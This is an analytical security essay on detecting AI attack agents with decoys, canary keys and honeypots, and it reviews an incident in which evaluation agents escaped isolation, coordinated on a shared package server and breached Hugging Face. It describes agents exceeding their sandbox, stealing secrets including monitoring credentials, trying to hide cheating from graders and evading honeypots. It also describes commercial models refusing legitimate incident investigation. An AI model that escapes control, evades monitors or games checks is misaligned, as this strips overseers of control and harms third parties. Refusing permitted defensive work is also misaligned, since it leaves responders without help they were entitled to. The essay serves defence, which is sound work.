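With this basic defence, the router identified ARTEX in all 51 valid runs, typically within half a minute. In 28 runs, it used a fixed rule on actions, which detected an attack on one of the predicted weak points. In the other 23, it detected a request for a fake interface or another decoy. The router then moved the agent to the copy, so we can't know how many of the 28 would have touched a decoy later. The result supports Tracebit's view that ARTEX often runs into decoys early, but decoys alone would have been slower or less reliable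 than decoys and rules together.

Roh and colleagues did not test a version that only blocked the attacks it recognised, so the study can't show how much of the protection came from deception. Ghifiardi's "not found" page provides that kind of comparison on a much smaller scale.

They also found that ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs with decoys. In five of those 30, it labelled something else in the same report as a decoy. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. Both were instructed to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts, but Opus's instructions specifically mentioned leaked credentials. Differences in the models, the surrounding software and the instructions could all have contributed to the different results.

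*AgentTrap* (2026) places fake web addresses beside a real vulnerable one. The real address stays reachable, as in Ghifiardi's first study. Roh and colleagues report that the decoys reduced attack success from 95.8% to 79.2%. Most attacks still succeeded, though the effect was larger than in Ghifiardi's two sessions. *AgentTrap* leaves to future work the question of whether the decoys interfere with legitimate users.

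An earlier paper, *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), presented 15 techniques for disrupting AI attackers, most of which don't rely on prompt injection. They include honeytokens designed for language models, misleading information that hides real assets, and loops that keep an agent busy. The paper reports that the techniques protected all 11 test machines, which came from "capture the flag" exercises, where players break into deliberately vulnerable computers. This is evidence that deception can stop an agent in such an exercise. It is weaker evidence of how often an agent will use a honeytoken, because any of the techniques could have protected the machines.

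### Why the results differ

Ghifiardi concludes that a trap has to be on the attacker's path. The results of the two studies are consistent with this. The agents used no decoys in two sessions when the bait was off to one side, and used the bait in 19 of 20 sessions when it replaced the leak. But Ghifiardi also changed the model between the studies, gave it more guidance and removed the real key, so placement may not account for the whole difference.

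The task probably matters at least as much. In Study 1 the agent had one goal and reached it in six requests. Tracebit's agents were told to explore an entire account, and an agent that opens more resources has more chances to open a decoy. For example, with nine decoys among 300 resources, the earlier formula gives a 17% chance of an alert for an agent that opens six resources at random, and 98% for one that opens a hundred.

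Criminals' use of ARTEX seems closer to Tracebit's task. Tracebit cites a Google report of an ARTEX agent that listed more than 110,000 objects from a company's directory of users and machines. A hijacked coding agent may behave more like the one in Study 1. If the injected text names a file and an address to send it to, the agent may send that file and touch nothing else.

Model size is a poor explanation for the result of Study 1. If weaker models were easier to fool, Ghifiardi's should have taken the bait more readily than the leading models that Tracebit tested. The studies also used different software around the models, which can change the result considerably. GPT-6 Astra reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs in Tracebit's October test with all nine techniques, but in none of 10 runs inside ARTEX with the same number of techniques.

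The environments differed too. Both had real weaknesses, but Ghifiardi's service displayed a working key on one page, while Tracebit's account usually required several steps, with decoys along the way. Tracebit also counts reading a fake secret as touching a decoy, whereas in Study 2 the agent had to use the key. Tracebit's lower threshold catches more attackers, but probably more honest agents too.

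I would give the most weight to how much searching an agent has to do before it reaches its goal. A test could check this by varying only the length of the search and keeping the model and environment the same. No published result here does so.

### Honest agents that take the bait

In Study 4, Ghifiardi ran several attacking agents against the service at the same time as one legitimate agent. The debug page again displayed a canary key, and the gateway cut off any client that used it.

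In one of these runs, with the 4-billion-parameter model, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but visited the debug page anyway and used the key it found there instead, so the gateway cut it off. In another run, with the larger model, the legitimate agent saw the canary key and didn't use it, but it also failed to export any records. A third run was of little use because six agents shared one computer and ran out of time after about five turns each.

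One of the three legitimate agents that ran on a language model therefore set off the decoy. Three runs are too few to estimate a rate, and the true figure could be anywhere from under 1% to over 90%. Larger models might also be better at using the key they were given. But PocketOS's agent was doing legitimate work at a real company when it used a token from an unrelated file.

Whether such an alert is false depends on what its owner wanted to learn. Ghifiardi's legitimate agent used a key from a debug page, though nobody had told it to. For a team looking for intruders, an alert would have been a false alarm, but the team that runs the agent might well want to know what it did. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait by AI clients as strong but inconclusive evidence.

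Ordinary software can also set off decoys, such as agent programs that connect to every MCP server on their list and indexing programs that follow planted links. A company that checks its repositories with TruffleHog, the program that exposed the intruder at Grafana Labs, would presumably test its own canary keys too unless it excluded them.

These examples show how false alarms can happen, but not how often they do. After each of 117 attacks on applications with decoys, Roh and colleagues sent a harmless web crawler through a separate connection. Their router never identified the crawler as an attacker, but marked it as suspicious twice because broken links on one application produced a burst of errors. The crawler only followed links. It didn't log in, search or try to repair a fault, and an agent is most likely to try an unfamiliar key when it is trying to repair something. None of the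 studies above measures how often coding agents touch decoys during ordinary work.

### What an alert is worth

A low false-alarm rate matters because misuse is rare. If nearly all activity is legitimate, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alerts than true ones, as Stefan Axelsson argued about intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

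Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions, of which 10 involve misuse. A classifier detects 99% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate sessions. A decoy detects only 40% of misuse, but its false-alarm rate depends on how the company's own agents behave. (All these figures are invented.)

| Detector | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with 1% false alarms | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
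| Decoy, touched in one legitimate session per 100,000 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Decoy, touched in one legitimate session per 1,000 | 4 | 100 | 4% |

In general, if π is the share of sessions that involve misuse, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

The classifier misses almost no cases, but someone has to examine about a hundred alerts to find each one. Although the decoy misses six cases in ten, its alerts in the second row are reliable enough to act on. In the third row, the decoy loses most of that advantage. It still produces far fewer alerts than the classifier, but a team that finds 25 false alarms for every real case will soon stop responding quickly.

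For at least half of the decoy's alerts to be true, legitimate agents would have to touch it in no more than about one session in 25,000. To show that a decoy meets this standard, a team would need about 75,000 legitimate sessions without a single touch, by the 3/*n* rule. The 117 crawler runs in Roh and colleagues' study can rule out only rates above about 2.6%, so there could still be as many as 2,600 false alarms in 100,000 sessions.

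Every agent in Tracebit's experiments was an attacker, so π = 1 and every alert was true, whatever the false-alarm rate would be among legitimate agents. The tests therefore provide information about *d* but not *f*, which a customer also needs to know.

The value of π depends on where the decoy is. A fake server on the public internet has no legitimate users, so nearly every visit is at least unwelcome. A fake key on a developer's laptop sits among files that a coding agent may search all day, so most of its alerts can be false, even if the same key would produce convincing alerts on the fake server.

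A team could also give priority to sessions that set off both detectors. If their errors were independent, the decoy in the third row and the classifier would together produce four true alerts and one false one. In practice the errors would probably overlap, because an honest agent that searches for keys can set off both.

### Which agent touched it

Knowing which model and program an agent uses can help a team sorting through these alerts tell whether the agent is its own or someone else's.

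In 2024, Reworr and Volkov put a honeypot on the public internet to find AI agents among its attackers. According to Ghifiardi, they embedded prompt injections and analysed the timing of responses. The injections were meant to make an agent reveal itself, since ordinary attack software would not understand them.

This approach seems to work less well on newer models. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried a published prompt injection that asked attacking agents to name their model. In 30 runs, no agent named its real model. In the records the researchers examined, every agent recognised the injection, and many concluded that they had found a trap but kept attacking.

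The researchers had more success when they made naming the model a condition of using the service. Their decoy MCP server opens a session only if the visitor fills in a field naming its model, and it promises valuable credentials afterwards. In the same comparison, agents named their model correctly in 14 of 15 runs. Agents often try several outdated names first, so the server rejects these, and the researchers use the first plausible name that remains.

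The server then requires the agent to write short documents, such as a log entry or a plan for undoing a change. Software compares the patterns of letters in this text with samples from known models. Using the writing alone, it identified the correct model out of 15 in 45% of runs on the MCP server and 54% on a second decoy service. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time. Using the declared name when there was a valid one, and the writing otherwise, raised accuracy to 90–92%.

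An attacker can tell an agent to lie about which model it is. When Pasquini and colleagues gave six models a false name to use, the accuracy of identifying them by their declared name fell from 95% to 8%. A classifier still identified the right model from its writing in 77% of runs, but it had already seen samples from all six and would probably do worse with an unfamiliar model.

Another decoy identifies the harness, the program that runs the model's commands. For instance, it waits 150 seconds before answering a request and records when the visitor gives up, because harnesses have different time limits. It correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs.

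If a company's own agents all run in Claude Code and the visitor appears to use another harness, the visitor is probably an outsider or an unapproved program. If the visitor appears to use Claude Code, that is much weaker evidence that it belongs to the company, because attackers use it too.

The same research points to a possible gap in canary credentials. Some harnesses hide part of any text that looks like a key before the model reads it. If an agent copies the shortened key into a request, the provider may not recognise it, so the owner may get no alert.

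All of this requires the agent to interact with a decoy for a while. Someone who tries a canary key once leaves a single request in the provider's log, which is rarely enough to tell one model from another. Pasquini and colleagues also note that some attack agents can recognise honeypots and avoid them, so a longer interaction with a decoy service gives an agent more chances to notice something wrong.

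## From alert to containment

Even an alert that a team trusts does little good if the attacker has finished by the time anyone acts on it. Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, proposed judging a defence by the clock, and followed the article with a book a year later. In a later magazine article, Schwartau gives the rule as

P > D + R

where P is how long protection holds an attacker up, D is how long it takes to detect the attack, and R is how long it takes to react and stop it. His example is a jewellery shop. An ordinary window gives way at once, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second and the robbers expect the police in two minutes, so they have 121 seconds inside. Schwartau calls this the exposure, E = D + R. If the glass held for three minutes, the police would arrive first.

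Schwartau recommends setting P to zero for computer networks too, because nobody knows how long their protections will hold against a new attack. In his example, a sensor notices an intruder in 10 seconds. It then takes two minutes to notify the person on duty, five for that person to get somewhere they can act, and two to fix the problem, so the intruder has 9 minutes and 10 seconds. He admits that five minutes is a generous estimate for his audiences, and that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

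### A key used within ten seconds

The harvester that took hrbrmstr's canary keys began using them within ten seconds. Suppose a similar thief copies the fake key in credentials.legacy and a real key from the coding agent's laptop, and starts using them ten seconds later. Measured from the theft, P is ten seconds. Using the fake key sets off the alert, but the provider's log entry takes five more minutes to arrive, so D is 5 minutes and 10 seconds. If a person then needs Schwartau's nine minutes to withdraw the real key, the thief can use it for 14 minutes.

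| Arrangement | D | R | How long the thief can use the real key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry after five minutes, then a person | 5 min 10 s | 9 min | 14 min |
| Log entry after five minutes, then automatic revocation | 5 min 10 s | 1 s | 5 min 1 s |
| Gateway that sees each request, with automatic revocation | 10 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |

(The one second is an assumption. The 0.3 seconds comes from Ghifiardi's test, described below.)

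Automatic revocation saves nine minutes but does not shorten the logging delay. Removing that delay requires detecting the request as it arrives. A company can do this for its own service by putting a gateway in front of it, but this doesn't work for a stolen AWS key because the thief sends requests straight to AWS.

Even the gateway doesn't strictly satisfy the rule, because the thief may use the real key before the fake one. How much this matters depends on what the thief wants. Copying a large store of files might take an hour, so a person who responds after 14 minutes can still stop most of them from being copied. But the deletion of PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so the same response would have come too late to prevent it.

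The program also has to revoke the real key, not the canary key, so it needs a list of the real credentials on the same laptop. A gap in that list can cause serious harm. In May 2026, attackers copied all of Grafana Labs' repositories because staff had missed one credential.

Average delays can make a defence look better than it is. The slowest log entry that Cox measured took over 16 hours, and D has no limit if no alert comes at all.

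### From a honeypot login to a refused request

In the third study of *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi tested automatic revocation on a machine in Google's cloud. The machine ran the mock records service behind a gateway, along with OpenCanary, an open-source honeypot that raises an alert when someone tries to log in. When OpenCanary reported a login attempt, a small adapter program removed the password from the report, signed the alert and sent it to the gateway, which then refused all requests from that client for 15 minutes.

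Ghifiardi gave the attacking client a valid key, so that any refusal would have to come from the alert and not from the ordinary access rules. Before the honeypot login, the client could export records with this key. OpenCanary recorded the login at 08:14:17.957, the gateway revoked the client 13 milliseconds later, and after another 76 milliseconds it refused the client's next export with the same key.

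The 303 milliseconds run from the start of the login to the first refusal the test observed. The figure includes the time the test spent sending requests and checking for results, so Ghifiardi calls it an upper bound. An earlier version of the gateway took 266 milliseconds. Both measurements were made on a quiet machine, and Ghifiardi did no load testing, so they don't show how long revocation would take on a busy one.

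After the revocation, all 100 requests from a separate legitimate client succeeded. This is good evidence that the gateway cut off only the intended client. The test didn't measure false alarms, because nothing in it led the legitimate client to the honeypot.

The attacker could also have exported the records before logging in to the honeypot, and the alert would then have come too late to stop the export. The study shows that D + R can be very short once an attacker touches a decoy, but not that attackers will touch one early enough.

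### Forged, stale and replayed alerts

When alerts can trigger a disconnection, anyone who can fake one can cut off any client. Ghifiardi's adapter therefore accepts reports only from the honeypot's address. It rejected a false report sent by the attacking client.

The signature protects the alert on its way from the adapter to the gateway. It is an HMAC, a short code computed from a message *m* and a secret key *k* that the sender and receiver share:

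t = HMAC(k, m)

The adapter sends *m* and *t* together. The gateway recomputes the code from *m* and its own copy of *k*, and rejects the alert if the result differs from *t*. An attacker who changes the client's address in *m* can't produce the matching code without *k*. Ghifiardi's test created a new secret for each run, and the gateway rejected an alert with an invalid signature.

An attacker can copy a genuine signed alert and send it again. The copy's signature is still valid, so the attacker could use it the next day to cut off the same client a second time. The gateway limits this by rejecting any alert older than 30 seconds. It also keeps a record of the alerts it has handled. In the test, it accepted a signed alert once and refused an identical copy.

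The gateway keeps this record and the list of revoked clients only in memory. If it restarted, it would presumably lose both and let the attacker back in. Ghifiardi lists this among the gaps between the laboratory and a production system.

Identifying the client is harder. The gateway uses the network address a connection comes from, and ignores the field where a client can claim to be forwarding someone else's request. When the revoked client used that field to claim another identity, it was still locked out. But everyone in an office may share one address, so revoking one person's agent could cut off the whole office. An attacker with many addresses could also get around the block, because in Ghifiardi's design a stolen key would still work from an address that hadn't touched the honeypot. So a real system would usually have to revoke the key as well, which interrupts the key's owner.

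### Why the response should be narrow and reversible

Whether automatic revocation is worthwhile depends on how often the alert is right and what a mistake costs. Let *q* be the share of alerts that are true, *H* the harm that revocation prevents when the alert is true, and *C* the cost of revoking a legitimate client. On average, revocation does more good than harm if

qH > (1 − q)C, or H/C > (1 − q)/q

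In the previous section's invented example, *q* was 80% when legitimate agents rarely touched the decoy, so *H* only has to be more than a quarter of *C*. When they touched it more often, *q* fell to 4%, so *H* has to be more than 24 times *C*.

A team can't do much about *q* while an attack is under way, but it can choose a response with a small *C*. Locking one client out for 15 minutes causes little disruption, so a fairly unreliable alert may justify it. Deleting the client's account or shutting down the service for everybody needs much better evidence. Fifteen minutes is also longer than Schwartau's nine minutes, so a person would have time to look at the alert and decide whether to extend the lockout. If nobody looks, an attacker can wait for the lockout to end.

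Containing one agent without disrupting others requires each agent to have its own identity. In Ghifiardi's fourth study, every agent carried a signed identity, and in one run the gateway revoked three attacking agents without affecting the others. It then refused 58 more requests from those three, including attempts to use the canary key again minutes later. The coding agent on the developer's laptop shares the developer's cloud key, so revoking that key would stop her work too.

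An attacker could also use automatic revocation against a legitimate agent. If they know where the honeypot is, they could hide text in a software package telling any agent that reads it to log in there. A coding agent that follows the instruction would lose its access. The signature, the time limit and the record of earlier alerts would not help, because the login is real and they don't show why the agent made it. If the agent installs security updates or sorts the company's alerts, losing it for 15 minutes could be useful to the attacker. Ghifiardi didn't test this attack, but one legitimate agent in the fourth study lost its access without any hidden instructions, because it preferred the planted key to its own.

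If a program replaces every real credential on the laptop each time a canary key is used, a thief who has the key can cause repeated interruptions. The first replacement is justified, since the thief probably took the real credentials too. After that, the team should retire the canary key and plant a new one, so that further attempts with the old key don't trigger another replacement.

It is sometimes better not to revoke anything at once. Stoll was able to locate his intruder only because he let the intruder keep reading. But that intruder was a person typing commands over a telephone line, and Stoll could watch him do it. An agent can do too much damage in the time it takes to trace it.

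### The alerts at OpenAI before the breach

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. It kept the agents in isolated environments, where they could get software packages from an internal server but had no direct internet access.

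On 12 May, an agent in a training run was missing a file and left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the server, partly with the help of information from the board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did next. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board or of its importance.

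On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find out which services respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. By then, the agents had had administrator access to the package server for about a day.

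OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. One likely explanation is that the agents were supposed to be hacking. A port sweep would be alarming on an accountant's computer but is roughly what one would expect during a test of hacking skill, so the responders may have thought they had explained the alert. They needed to know whether the agents had gone beyond the machines they were supposed to attack. A decoy outside those machines could have made this clearer, since no ExploitGym task would have required an agent to touch it.

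The agents' activity overloaded the package server late on 4 July, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised administrator account and scripts that let the agents run commands on the server. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server with the known flaws blocked. The tests resumed on 7 July. By shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again, and that afternoon they started a new message board.

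OpenAI's response on 5 July was narrow. It repaired the server but let models that had learned to misuse the old one return to the same test. Some had been in training while the first message board and the route to the internet were still open. The models also still had a reason to look for another way out. In OpenAI's own evaluations, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them.

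### How Hugging Face noticed

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. They found other people's Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and used them, along with flaws in the company's systems, to break in between 11 and 13 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions over more than four days. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test or a related one.

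According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, a language model sorts the records from the company's security tools to separate real signals from noise. The company found the intrusion by connecting several of these signals. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) points out that Hugging Face did this without OpenAI's help.

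Hugging Face gave more detail on 27 July in its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to a summary on noze's company blog, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of security produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority as they should have, and nobody connected the signals while the attack was running. The agents' last recorded action was on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access.

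Most of the attack happened over a weekend, so Schwartau's figure of 64 hours seems realistic. Hugging Face says its improved alerting now pages someone within minutes of a serious signal "any day of the week", which suggests that this did not always happen before.

By the time-based rule, Hugging Face could have stopped much of this. The agents ran their first command on one of its machines at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. According to noze, they had full control of a machine at 19:53 and administrator access to several clusters at 22:43. If an early signal had paged somebody within minutes, they would have had more than three hours to act before the agents fully controlled a machine, and more than six before the agents had administrator access to the clusters.

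It was also hard to find out what the agents had taken, because they had disguised much of the data they sent. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets that were revealed by reproducing the agents' encoding. Canary strings would have been just as hard to find by searching, but the use of a canary credential would still have raised an alert.

Hugging Face tried to use commercial language models in its investigation, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish studying an attack from carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, and says it then did in hours what would usually take days. A company that plans to use a model in its response should check beforehand that the model will do the work, because a refusal adds to R.

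### The alert of 19 July

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, which carries Reuters reporting based on people familiar with the investigation, dates the first contact to around 20 July. OpenAI said the reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

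An alert about another ExploitGym run, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, led the company to the answer. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool reported unusual identity-related requests by accounts belonging to the package server. The alert resembles the tripwire on identity calls described earlier, although OpenAI doesn't say whether a fixed rule or a comparison with normal behaviour triggered it. Responders began to stop the active runs at 17:37.

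That was a delay of 5 hours and 34 minutes. At 14:43, less than halfway through it, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a secrets store. Just over an hour later, they had full control of one of the machines underneath their isolated environment, and they later gained administrator rights over the cluster. To prevent the theft of the secrets, OpenAI would have had to react in less than 2 hours and 40 minutes.

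The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these, but such credentials might let an intruder interfere with the alerts meant to reveal it. Reuters cites one unnamed person who said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests of the models. OpenAI's report says the models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work to hide cheating, but that none of the observed attempts changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw. Neither account establishes whether agents could have used the stolen credentials to disable the monitoring tool. It would be safer to keep such credentials in a separate store that no research machine can reach.

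On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved in an outside account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, uses OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so because the intruder had used them. The two companies had been investigating the same agents. According to OpenAI's report, Hugging Face had already revoked two of the credentials, and had also come across the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

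OpenAI therefore detected its agents' attack on another company only indirectly, a week after Hugging Face had ended it. OpenAI's report mentions no alert between 5 and 19 July, although the whole breach took place between those dates.

### Would a decoy have helped?

Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face describes having decoys in place before the incident. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July refers to "decoy activity", but the phrase means the intruder's distractions.

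A canary credential among Hugging Face's stored secrets would have had a good chance of raising an alert. The agents collected credentials for cloud accounts, code repositories and the company's chat service, and tested whether many of them worked. OpenAI's timeline records a test of a chat token at 21:06 on the Saturday. If the agents had also tested a canary key that evening, Hugging Face could have known about the intrusion more than a day before it ended. But the agents might have overlooked the key or recognised it as a fake.

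But another alert would not have been enough by itself, since Hugging Face already had signals that nobody escalated. A single alert from a canary credential can justify waking somebody up, whereas an odd network connection may look serious only beside several other odd events. The company would still have had to set up the alert to page someone on a Saturday night.

At OpenAI, a fake secret in the store that the agents emptied on 19 July would have caught them reading it, but more than two hours after the alert that OpenAI already had. A fake administrator key on the package server in May or June might have been more useful. The agents searched that server constantly, and the key would have helped to show that they were looking for more than software packages.

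### What OpenAI changed

In its August report, OpenAI says it is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, together with programs that regularly test whether its controls work. It doesn't say what the tripwires are or where it will put them. It is also installing more sensors on individual machines and restricting the agents' network access.

OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning and tool use beyond internal coding work to training and evaluations. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the run. If the teams can't conclusively rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. According to the report, staff make that decision, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article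 about the report, describes the pause as automatic. OpenAI is working separately on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

OpenAI is also building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by agent, task or type of work. Responders could use them to stop every ExploitGym run at once without interrupting unrelated research. Such a pause is fairly easy to reverse, because OpenAI can rerun the evaluations later.

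If each half-hour target is only just met, an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause. On 19 July, that would have been quick enough to prevent the theft of the secrets, if the pause had taken effect immediately. It would be too slow against a thief who uses a key within ten seconds, so OpenAI still needs measures that can block such use without waiting for a person.

The rule about pausing may matter more than the faster notification. On 27 June, staff let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new rule they would need a firm reason to let it continue. Staff could still interpret the rule in the old way, because the responders in June had traced the port sweep to a known test, and someone in a hurry might accept that as proof of a false alarm. OpenAI plans to define which behaviour requires escalation, including attempts to get around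 boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Applied strictly, those definitions would have required escalation for the message board alone.

OpenAI claims that its present monitoring of models' reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the models' reasoning often described explicitly what they were doing, including their attempts to deceive the test's graders. But OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident closely. The report gives no false-alarm rate for the monitors, so we can't easily tell how seriously staff would have taken the page. OpenAI's staff had also known about the port sweep two weeks before the breach and had decided to let the agents continue.

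## Combining prevention and detection in a deployment

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began restricting their network access and adding tripwires at the same time. A small company can do something similar for the coding agent on its developer's laptop by setting up four boundaries around the agent and planting a decoy behind each one, where the agent shouldn't be able to reach.

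A decoy's position affects what its alert means. An honest agent may come across credentials.legacy in its own working folder and try it, as Ghifiardi's legitimate agent did with the key on the debug page. But it can't reach a decoy behind a boundary while the boundary holds. An alert that someone reached one therefore means that the boundary has failed or that they had proper access to the other side. Some of these decoys also report attempts that the boundary stopped, which can reveal a hijacked agent even when prevention has worked. The company may want to keep credentials.legacy too, because a hijacked agent may search for keys without trying to cross a boundary.

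### Four boundaries around the coding agent

The company first moves its real secrets out of the agent's reach. It gives the agent a separate user account on the laptop, which can't open the developer's files, and moves the cloud key into a program called a broker. This addresses the failure at PocketOS, where an agent found a powerful token in a file unrelated to its task. Finding every secret is the hard part. GitGuardian recommends in Help Net Security that companies search machines for exposed credentials as well as plant decoys, because the search produces a list of working keys to revoke. GitGuardian sells both services, but the advice is sound. The company also plants a fake key among the developer's own files. If someone uses it, the agent may have got into her account, although a credential-stealing program that she installed by mistake would raise the same alert.

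The agent still needs to start programs on the staging server. For each task, the broker gives it a temporary key that allows only this and expires after an hour. In response to the OpenAI breach, IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) similarly recommends limiting each secret to a specific task, replacing any that agents have seen, and removing permissions that an identity holds permanently. If a thief waits 11 days, Mandiant's average, the key will have expired. A thief who acts within ten seconds can use it for almost the full hour, but only to start programs on the staging server.

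The decoy behind this second boundary is a storage folder of invented data, named like a backup of the production database. The provider logs every attempt to read it. If the provider refuses a request from the agent's key, the permissions worked, but something holding the key tried to exceed them. If the provider allows the request, the permissions are wider than anyone intended. The company would then discover the problem without losing real data, whereas PocketOS discovered what its token could do only after losing its database.

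The third boundary isolates the programs that the agent runs by putting them in a container, a compartment with its own files, on a virtual machine that holds nothing else of value. A malicious package can then damage the container but can't easily reach the laptop. In *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*, Cox (2026) suggests giving every container its own canary credential and planting another that only the virtual machine's administrator account can read. Use of the second credential shows that an intruder has left the container or gained administrator rights. These decoys work only if the intruder tries them. Cox's company, Tracebit, sells such decoys, and he matched them to the steps of the attack after those steps had become public, so his comparison doesn't test whether they would have worked.

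Isolation can fail even when no agent breaks out, because agents can communicate through resources they share. OpenAI's agents, for example, exchanged messages through a shared package server. noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026) notes that blocking network traffic between two programs does not stop them from writing to a shared folder. Shared folders therefore need separate restrictions.

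The fourth boundary restricts outgoing connections. A proxy lets the agent reach the code repository, the cloud provider and a package server, and blocks all other connections. This would stop a hijacked agent from emailing a customer file to a stranger, but not from uploading it to the stranger's account at the same cloud provider, unless the proxy can tell the accounts apart. Rapid7 says a company also needs other measures, including narrow credentials, monitoring and fast containment.

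To test this boundary, Cox proposes a server on the public internet that imitates a package registry. The company puts the server's address and a unique login in the agent's environment but leaves the server off the proxy's approved list. If the login arrives at the server, either something has got past the proxy or someone has copied the login and used it elsewhere. The sender's address helps distinguish these cases, and the login shows which agent's environment it came from. A canary key for AWS would be a poor test of this boundary because the agent may contact AWS legitimately.

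### A response for each alert

The company decides in advance what each alert will trigger, so nobody has to work out a response at night. The automatic steps below are narrow and mostly reversible, for the reasons given in the previous section.

| Alert | Automatic step | What a person does next |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses the fake key from the developer's files | The broker stops issuing keys to this agent | Replace her real credentials and find out which program read the file |
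| The provider refuses a request for the decoy folder | The broker cancels that task's key | Read the agent's record for hidden instructions |
| The provider allows a request for the decoy folder | The broker cancels all keys with the same permissions | Correct the permissions and check what else they allowed |
| Someone uses the administrator's fake key | The network disconnects the virtual machine | Rebuild the machine from a clean copy |
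| The unique login reaches the fake registry | The proxy blocks this agent | Find the route out and close it for every agent |

Rebuilding systems may be quicker than cleaning them. According to Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training company SANS, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because its staff couldn't tell scattered test code from real hidden malware.

### When layers fail together

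Suppose prevention stops 95 of 100 attempts, and detection catches 60% of the remaining five in time for someone to stop them. Detection then catches three and two get through. (The figures here are invented.) In general, if prevention stops a share *p* of *N* attempts and detection catches a share *c* of those that get past it, the number that succeed is

N(1 − p)(1 − c)

The hard term to estimate is *c*. Vendors usually measure the share of all attempts that a detector catches, but *c* is the share it catches of those that have already got past prevention. The two rates are equal only if the layers fail independently. If attempts that get past prevention usually evade detection too, the detector might catch only 10% of them, and an average of 4.5 attempts would get through both layers.

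| Detector | Caught among the 95 that prevention stops | Caught among the 5 that get past it | Caught among all 100 | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails independently of prevention | 57 | 3 | 60 | 2 |
| Tends to fail together with prevention | 59.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 4.5 |
| Decoy behind the boundary | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In a test on all 100 attempts, the first two detectors would both score 60%, although one lets through more than twice as many attacks as the other. The decoy would look nearly useless in the same test because it raises an alert only when someone has got past prevention, but it does as well as the first detector on the attempts that get that far.

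Layers can fail together because they share a component. OpenAI's package server was the only permitted route out of the test environment, which noze points out made it the entire perimeter. The server had an old interface that accepted a token with an invalid signature and returned one with administrator rights. If such a server also kept the only record of what agents sent through it, an agent that took it over could bypass the restriction and erase the evidence. Layers can also fail together when one account controls both. OpenAI had stored credentials for its monitoring sensors among the secrets that its agents stole.

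An agent's skill can have the same effect. An agent that can find a new flaw in a container may also be good at recognising a fake key. Tracebit acknowledged in its October tests that more capable models are harder to deceive, so *c* could fall just as stronger attackers get past prevention more often.

The hardest case to fix is an attack that uses only permitted actions. A hijacked agent that mails one customer file to an approved address satisfies the access rules, stays inside its container and touches none of the four decoys. A fifth decoy probably wouldn't help, so the company would need a different control, such as requiring approval before the agent sends customer data anywhere.

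### Telling one's own agents

A company could tell its agents which keys are decoys. That would reduce false alarms, but a hijacked agent could pass the list to its attacker, and an agent that oversteps its task would know which keys to avoid. Keeping the decoys secret protects them, but an agent may then assume it can use any key it finds for its task.

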